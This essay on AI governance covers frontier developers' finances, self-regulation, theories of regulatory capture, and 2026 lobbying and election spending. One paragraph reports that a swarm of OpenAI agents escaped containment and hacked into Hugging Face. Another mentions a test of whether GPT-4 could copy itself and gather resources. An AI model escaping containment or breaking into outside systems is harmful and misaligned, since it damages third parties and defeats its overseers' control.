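# Profit motives, regulatory capture and hidden information in AI governance

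## Who builds advanced AI, what they earn and who checks them

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company policies that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers earn money when customers use the models, but some of the harm this can cause falls on people who are not customers. Developers usually know far more about what a model can do than those people or their governments do.

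### The developers and their release decisions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, get nearly all their income from AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The two companies' main American rivals, Google (the Gemini models), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok), also have other businesses. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete as well. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a news profile, reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, a small unit of the text that a model reads or writes.

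For each new model, the developer chooses what to test for and, after reading the results, whether to release the model, hold it back or release it with some abilities blocked. It also chooses how much of this to publish. Laws in the European Union and a few US states now regulate some of these choices, but the company that will sell a model still has most of the say over whether it is safe enough to sell. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

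Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that the tester sets. One of Anthropic's measures how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, which matters because a model that does AI research could speed up the building of its successors. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives scores of 50.3% for a model named Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model that Anthropic had not released by August 2026. Anthropic made the choice to keep the second model in-house, and thezvi suggests several good reasons it might have had. It may have specialised the model for internal work, or may consider it too capable or too dangerous to sell.

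Developers report many of their test results in a system card, a document published with a model that also covers its risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, included an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The versions the group tried could not. The developer writes the card, so it also decides which tests to include.

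A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which risks require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. It is a form of self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry writes, applies and can change itself. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post hostile to the company, one commitment in the policy had real force, the promise to pause development if Anthropic's models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, and it did not need anyone's permission to do so.

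A government agreement can also amount to something close to self-regulation. In September 2026, six technology executives signed President Trump's AI safety agreement on behalf of their companies. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* that they agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The agreement is voluntary, so a company can fall short of it without breaking the law.

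Only months before, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in is an example of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who carry out an activity and profit from it, as with factory smoke. If OpenAI paid Hugging Face for everything the intrusion cost, OpenAI would bear the cost itself and the externality would disappear. Unless a developer makes such a payment, voluntarily or because a rule requires it, the cost doesn't appear in its accounts.

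### The money at stake

Anthropic's finances are easier to trace than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose them before it could sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion.

OpenAI has published no equivalent accounts. The most common substitute is a run rate, or annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. A company that sells $1 billion of access in November has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion in the year to date and sells less in December. OpenAI's run rate combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street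 Journal report from early December. Anthropic also gives a run rate, but in a securities filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through certain cloud marketplaces, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and treats the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud provider kept $20, Anthropic's method would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI's would record $80, though either company would keep $80. Both methods follow accepted accounting rules, but a direct comparison makes Anthropic's revenue look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both used the same method.

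The public learned OpenAI's quarterly results from unnamed people after the company briefed investors on 10 November. One gave the revenue figure reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Another gave the operating loss to The Information, a technology news site, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats that site's account.

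| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $81 billion, end of October 2026; company filing (NDTV Profit) | About $50 billion, end of November 2026; unnamed sources (Hindustan Times) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion; company figure (Bloomberg) | $10 billion; one unnamed source (Bloomberg) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million; company filing (Financial Express) | $10.9 billion; one unnamed source (PYMNTS) |
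| Commitments to buy or lease computing power | $900.9 billion, about half of it before the end of 2030 (NDTV Profit) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (Hindustan Times) |

Anthropic had a net loss of $104.04 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that involved no spending. The company had raised money through instruments that convert into shares, and the recorded value of what it owed their holders rose with its valuation. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

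Income on this scale depends heavily on new models. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. Its run rate then stayed flat for two months, which the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal attributed largely to the weak debut of the next model, GPT-6.2. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. If a firm in that position held back a good model for two months, the delay would visibly reduce its revenue. Federal requirements could also hurt the industry's profits if they slow releases or force companies to change how their products behave, according to Reuters. Even enforcing existing terms of service can cost money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including rival laboratories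 that train their own models on Claude's answers. Applied to nine months' revenue, that share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Fixed costs add to the pressure on Anthropic to keep growing. Its customers can cut their usage at any time, but many of its computing contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, almost exactly its revenue run rate on that date. The company is not short of cash, with $146.6 billion available, including credit lines, before it sold any shares to the public. But its ability to pay its bills depends on continued growth.

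Much of this money flows to the companies that own the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% above a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives slightly different totals, $207 billion for the quarter and close to $750 billion for the year, probably because the two counts include different things. Both are sound measures of capital spending, since the companies report it to their shareholders, but they don't separate AI from other spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. Most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google,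 Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

Investors have begun to ask when the return will come. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* summarises a Reuters analysis that put the capital spending of the same four companies and Oracle at $556.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against $542.9 billion of cash from their operations. It was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending had exceeded their operating cash. Some of these firms also have an interest in a developer's growth both as investors and as cloud providers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud and about $114.5 billion to Google's.

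Selling shares to the public brings in more money and more investors who expect a return. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft filing, which it made public on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The price fell below the listing price at one point but was 45% above it in early December. OpenAI disclosed a confidential filing on 8 June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), but has put off any listing until 2027. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

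### Who checks the developers

A share offering also creates a kind of outside check. Before Anthropic could sell shares, US law required it to describe its business and its risks in a registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales. Anthropic devoted 93 of the statement's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It conceded that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a kind of warning few companies have put in writing.

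But the law requires the filing for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic told the public little about the risks to everyone else. The framing of one warning supports this objection. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The consequences it listed, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, were safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, all of which could hurt the business. The SEC does not vouch for the contents either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

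Anthropic's founders and a trust hold power inside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Anthropic defends this concentration of control as a way to reduce AI's risks. It does protect managers from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also protects them from everyone else. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing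 that the founders, with the employees' votes, can overrule the trust.

### The argument and where it can fail

Critics of the industry argue that a company earning billions by releasing models has both a reason to resist rules that would slow it down and the means to do so. If its influence turns policy against the public interest, the result is regulatory capture. The company also makes its own safety decisions, and critics say it has a reason to test less or wait less than it would if it bore all the losses from an accident. Legislators, journalists, people injured by a model and others who might object need facts that the company holds. If they cannot get those facts, no outside body can hold the company accountable by demanding an explanation and imposing consequences.

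Profit motives, industry influence and hidden information do not always weaken AI oversight. Developers understand their systems better than legislators do, so their advice can improve a rule. They also disagree with one another. Reuters reports that OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, while Anthropic gave at least $40 million to one that opposes federal laws that would override state AI laws. Profit can also favour caution, because failing to manage safety risks could damage a company's brand and results, as Anthropic warns its investors. Some information would help attackers if released. A lack of information also doesn't always explain inaction, because even a developer's own public warning may reach no one with both the power and a reason to respond.

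## When industry influence counts as regulatory capture

Companies influence most of the laws that affect them, and their influence improves some of those laws. Regulatory capture is influence that turns policy against the public interest. People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean, more narrowly, that the largest companies want strict rules because those rules keep out smaller rivals. This narrower idea comes from an economist who was writing about airlines, trucks and oil.

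### From airline licences to weak rules

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", contrary to a common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. An industry with political power can use the state's ability to compel people, which no company has. It can ask for money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.

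Stigler thought most industries would rather have limits on new competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Five firms splitting a yearly subsidy of $1 billion get $200 million each, but only $100 million each once five more firms enter the market. A rule that keeps newcomers out prevents this. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

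Stigler knew that some regulation hurts the industry it applies to, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he treated such cases as exceptions. That was probably too strong, and a fifty-year assessment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of his article's five main weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has defended a milder version, which the blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Peltzman points out that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that new drugs are safe and effective, and a large drug company can bear the cost much more easily than a small one. The banking reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2008 were meant to make banks safer, and their costs drove many small banks out of business.

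Later researchers also studied industries that want less regulation. Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the field in 2006, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited a book on preventing capture in 2013. By then the idea covered rules that are too weak and good rules that officials barely enforce. It also covered what researchers call cultural capture, where officials come to share the industry's outlook without being offered anything. This may happen because they have the same background as the people they regulate, move in the same circles or admire them.

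Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, drew on this work to define regulatory capture. Under their definition, a policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying or job offers. Successful lobbying for a rule that benefits the public is therefore not regulatory capture.

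Suppose a legislature wants developers to report serious AI accidents within 24 hours. Developers explain that they usually can't tell what went wrong that quickly, so the legislature extends the limit to 72 hours. If the reports become more useful as a result, the developers have given expert advice, which governments need a lot of in a technical field. Now suppose the developers persuade the legislature to exempt accidents that happen inside their own companies. If these turn out to be the accidents the public most needed to know about, this is capture, even if every meeting was legal and the developers sincerely thought the exemption was sensible.

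If a developer bribes a committee chair who takes the money and changes nothing, both have committed a crime, but there is no capture because the policy stayed the same. A bribe that did buy the exemption would be one way of achieving capture, though Wei and colleagues leave bribes out of their study as less relevant to the United States. Finally, the legislature might write the exemption on its own because it misunderstood where accidents happen, which would be an honest error. The law would have the same wording that the developers lobbied for, so no one could identify capture by reading it.

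### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

Stigler also had to explain why voters in a democracy put up with rules that cost them money. He argued that voting on every issue would be far too burdensome, so people elect representatives and leave the details to them. He also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large group of consumers who know little about the issue, as ProMarket (2021) explains.

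Suppose a rule costs five firms $200 million each and saves 100 million people $20 each. It saves $2 billion in total and costs $1 billion, so it is worth having. But each firm has ten million times as much at stake as each person. If one firm could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbying, it would save $20 million on average, so the lobbying would be worthwhile even if the other four firms did nothing. A person who gave $20 to a campaign for the rule would get the money back only if her donation decided the outcome, and reading the bill would probably take more than $20 worth of her time.

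In principle, the public could match the firm's $5 million if 100 million people each gave five cents. But it is very hard to collect money from that many people, and those who refused would save their $20 anyway.

The same arithmetic applies to a rule that the firms want. A licensing rule might bring the five firms $200 million each in extra profit by keeping rivals out, and raise prices by $20 for each of 100 million customers. The customers would lose $2 billion while the firms gained $1 billion, but no single customer would have much reason to fight the rule. Stigler's logic predicts who will put more effort into influencing a rule, but whether the result is too much regulation or too little depends on what the firms want.

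The example assumes that the firms agree, whereas AI developers spend money against each other. It also assumes that no one pays to represent the public, which may not hold for AI. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece. Donors like him could make up for the public's weak incentive to organise. The piece instead concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the campaign to regulate Anthropic. The donations fit both readings, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the campaign's proposed rules would be good for people who own no shares.

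### What AI policy experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn what capture of AI policy would look like in practice. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few worked in Britain or the European Union. The researchers kept the interviews anonymous so that the experts could talk freely about private dealings.

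They first asked what AI regulation should achieve, since judging whether a policy goes against the public interest requires some idea of what that interest is. The answers contained 14 goals. Preventing harm was the most common, coming up in 15 interviews, followed by beneficial use in seven. Innovation came up in three and privacy in one.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. They described exemptions for particular companies, requirements that fall on the businesses that use a model instead of the developer that trained it, and governments that settle for self-regulation. One pointed to attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would qualify. Fewer talked about poor enforcement, probably because the United States, Britain and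 the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. One who did recalled that officials had let Facebook break rules against racially targeted housing advertisements for years because the officials did not understand what was happening.

Stigler's worry that firms would use regulation to keep rivals out came up in only three interviews, and two of the three experts doubted that it applied. One said that developers weren't trying to build such barriers because they had not yet made a successful business out of their products. That reason no longer holds, now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a month. The other said that regulatory barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. This is still a good argument about the largest models, but it is weaker for companies that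 train smaller ones, which a broad rule could also cover.

Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that it was captured. Their interviews are good evidence of what informed people worried about, but not of how common each worry was, because the interviewees were not a random sample. The researchers also did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and such people might have worried more about excessive rules.

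The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious. It treats capture as already happening and reports 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The count is evidence for the second part of the definition, industry influence. It is weaker evidence for the first part, because a company can use one of these mechanisms and fail, or get a policy that does no harm. News articles are also more likely to cover influence that looks improper than a routine meeting in which a company corrected a mistake in a draft.

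### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Many critics saw this as a repeat of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Econlib, an economics website, argues that OpenAI's need to earn a return for its shareholders gives it an incentive to seek profit through regulatory capture instead of by constantly improving its product.

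Altman may have wanted to shut out competitors, but Congress never created the licence, so this was not capture under the two-part definition. The harder question is whether it would have been capture if Congress had agreed.

Whether licensing AI developers would have been regulatory capture depends on what the licence would have required. To get a licence, an airline had to show that the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could always say that it didn't. A safety licence would instead depend on whether a model was dangerous. If the agency licensed every developer that passed the same tests, and the tests prevented serious accidents, the public could benefit as well as OpenAI, as with drug approval. But the tests might just list what OpenAI already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices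 into law so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Even this would not prove capture, because the company's practices might be ones that everybody should follow.

A company that supports regulation in general may still oppose particular rules. OpenAI, for example, lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries strict requirements. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A single company could seek both strict rules that burden its rivals and loose rules for itself.

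Critics have since made the same charge against Anthropic. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm calls for more regulation. That scepticism is sensible, but the head of an established firm would also call for regulation if he thought it was needed, so the call alone doesn't show that he is wrong.

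### Carney's objection to the word "capture"

The argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He also asked Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, and wanted the government to help the companies discuss their pace, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called on the companies to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption to form a cartel. Insisting on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

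The economic case for Sacks's view is that the fixed costs of regulation take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI can employ a building full of lawyers while three people in a garage cannot. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that brought in $10 million. The law could exempt small companies, which would answer most of this objection but would not help a challenger about to outgrow the exemption.

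Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, thinks critics are wrong to call the AI companies' proposals "regulatory capture". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) calls them "regulatory robbery" instead, arguing that capture is unnecessary because big business already "has custody, as the father of the regulations".

He has a point about ordinary usage, because "capture" suggests an independent regulator that an industry later takes over, and a company that proposes the rule itself has nothing to take over. But Stigler's theory doesn't require an independent regulator. Stigler wrote that an industry may actively seek regulation, and he described the result as "acquired". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture". Wei and colleagues' definition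 doesn't require a takeover either. Writing the first draft of a rule is a powerful form of industry influence, so a company that drafts a harmful rule and sees it become law has achieved capture whether or not anyone resisted.

Carney's objection therefore affects what the problem is called more than how to test for it. If Congress passed Amodei's audit requirement word for word, the second part of the definition would obviously hold. The first would still be open, because a rule can serve both the company that wrote it and the public. One would have to ask whether the audits found dangers the companies had missed and whether fewer competitors survived.

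### Fear as an invitation to capture

Some opponents of AI regulation think the trouble starts before any company drafts a rule. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, traces a pattern from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then legislate. He argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed knowledge needed to write good rules for a fast-changing technology. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that legislators without expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, and that those firms end up writing the rules. Dickinson adds that rules are slow and difficult for agencies to change, so a bad one can last long after the fear has passed.

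On this view, it makes little difference whether a company's warnings are sincere. A company that believes its products are dangerous will still make the public more afraid and be there to advise legislators when they ask for help.

But a company that raises the alarm can't be sure of controlling the government's response. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take some of its models offline for 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) blames Anthropic for inviting government intervention out of self-interest. If Anthropic did seek intervention for its own benefit, the controls harmed it instead. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, the department lifted them only after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious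 activity. This looks more like regulation that Stigler said the state can thrust upon an industry. Anthropic has since called the arrangement a possible "template for effective global coordination", so it might yet suit the company if the government applied the same terms to its rivals.

Dickinson would instead rely on laws that apply to everybody, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for injury, which are harder for one industry to shape. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* also favours liability over audits, because liability grows with the harm a product does, and notes that Amodei's essay does not mention liability. But general laws mostly work after the harm has happened, and an injured person has to find out who caused it. A decision to pass no AI laws would not be free of industry influence either. Many of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared that companies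 would obtain this outcome.

An industry's success also does not settle whether its influence counts as regulatory capture. Sacks had complained that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good reply to the claim that safety rules ruin industries, but it does not answer the charge of capture, because an industry may also thrive when its rules keep competitors out.

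### Why capture is hard to prove

The definition depends on the public interest, which people disagree about. Two people could agree on all the effects of a licensing law and still disagree about whether it was capture, because one cares most about preventing accidents and the other about cheap and varied products. This problem doesn't show up in the numerical example because everything there is measured in dollars. In a real dispute, an accuser can at least say which goal the policy damaged. If a company says that a rule will reduce accidents and the rule only reduces competition, the policy has failed by the company's own standard, and nobody needs to settle the other 13 goals first.

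It is also hard to know what would have happened without the company's influence. When a bill dies after heavy lobbying, the lobbying may have killed it, or the bill may never have had the votes. Most of the relevant meetings are private, which is why Wei and colleagues relied on interviews.

Stigler partly addressed this problem by comparing American states. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. States where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and so were less threatened by trucks, allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if railways had influenced the limits. States with more farm trucks and better roads also allowed heavier trucks. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter of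 the variation for six-wheel trucks.

A pattern like this could have some other cause, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for one rule that Stigler found in Texas and Louisiana. The load limit was 14,000 pounds for a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Researchers could similarly compare state AI laws to see whether the weakest are in the states where developers have the most at stake. So far, there are too few of these laws to learn much from the comparison. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, would make the comparison impossible for whatever the federal law covered.

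Finally, the accusation of capture is useful to lobbyists. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who make it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They also cite Laura Adler's 2021 study of taxis and ride-hailing in Boston, which examined how talk of regulatory capture made deregulation seem legitimate. An investor in AI start-ups who says that safety rules are a plot by OpenAI and Anthropic may be right, but he would also save money without them.

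Some people who make the accusation still want AI to be regulated. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) says that Trump is a fool to claim AI needs no regulation, but that the government should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He shares Townhall's suspicion of the companies, but concludes from it that someone else should write the rules.

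## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

An AI company that wants a different law can pay lobbyists, help elect friendly candidates, hire people who used to write the rules, give officials information they lack, or persuade the public that the law is bad. Most of this is legal, and much of it leaves a record. But the record mostly shows how hard a company tried, and few researchers have come close to showing that those efforts changed a rule.

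### Lobbying

US organisations that employ lobbyists must report every quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects they raised. From July to September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million. Each sum was a company record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which summarises The Verge's reading of the federal filings. OpenAI had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter before 2026, and Anthropic's highest quarterly spending in 2025 was slightly above that. Some older technology companies still spend more, with Apple at $3.1 million in the same three months and Google regularly above $3 million a quarter.

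These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic spent about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of its revenue that quarter. It lobbied on issues including export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI lobbied on issues including copyright, the oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

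Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its position, so OpenAI's report doesn't show whether the company asked for stronger or weaker safety oversight. The federal totals also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, and the reports don't show what officials did after the meetings. To judge whether the lobbying worked, a researcher would need to compare drafts of a law from before and after the lobbying. That is possible for the European Union's AI Act but hard in Washington, where Congress has passed very little AI legislation.

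### Two campaign networks with opposite aims

AI companies and their investors spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, US political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI, and each had one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans.

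The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

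Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. Even if the network follows this condition, the gift can help its campaigns by freeing other donors' money for them.

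The spending totals and results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published a few days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| Large donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each (Stan); Brockman, $25 million (NDTV Profit) | Anthropic, about $40 million to the nonprofit (Scripps News); its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million (Sledge) |
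| Spending | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | More than $63 million, by its own count (NDTV Profit) |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

The two spending figures add up to about $117 million. Stan gives a lower total for all AI super PACs, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker covers only congressional races, so it leaves out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on a candidate for governor of Florida. The rest of the gap may be money that the networks spent on something other than a particular candidate. Either total is well below the $445 million that Elon Musk alone put into the election.

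Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. Gold reported that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as part of a race with China. A candidate's victory after such a campaign doesn't show that voters accepted the network's view of regulation.

### Safe seats and the November results

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many of them were running in safe seats. If a group gives money to 40 candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 of them would probably have won without the money. A high win rate in such races therefore doesn't show whether the spending changed who won.

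In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) describes the "back the winners" strategy of crypto and AI groups, which she thinks they use to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates. In competitive races, however, the side they supported lost nine of the first twelve that news organisations called. Most of the losing money came from the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. White also counts a Colorado race as a win for the industry's side because Public First opposed the loser, but Leading the Future would probably not count it as a win.

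South Carolina's Senate race is better evidence about AI money specifically. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate, while White puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and Graham might have lost by more without the money, so the result can't show that it had no effect. But nearly $5 million was not enough to win her the seat in a Republican-leaning state when the public had turned against her party and against data centres.

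The networks seem to have expected this. Just before the election, Sledge calculated from federal records and independent race ratings that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future gives another reason in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, saying that primaries are a better place to build a candidate's name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy.

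Spending on primaries in safe seats is a reasonable strategy, because the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her Democratic primary after a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million helping her. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has since promised to regulate chatbots. AI money is probably most likely to have put someone in office in a close primary with few voters, although an incumbent like Foushee had other advantages.

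The money may also buy access to a candidate who would have won anyway. The early evidence is mixed. Leading the Future's arm for Democrats spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who wants federal AI legislation to preserve innovation, though he might well have wanted that without the money. Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor of Florida, won and then came out in favour of the state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so even a legislator who always voted as the donors wanted might have done so without the donation. A change of position after receiving the money would be stronger evidence of influence, but neither Donalds nor McAdams moved in the direction the donors wanted.
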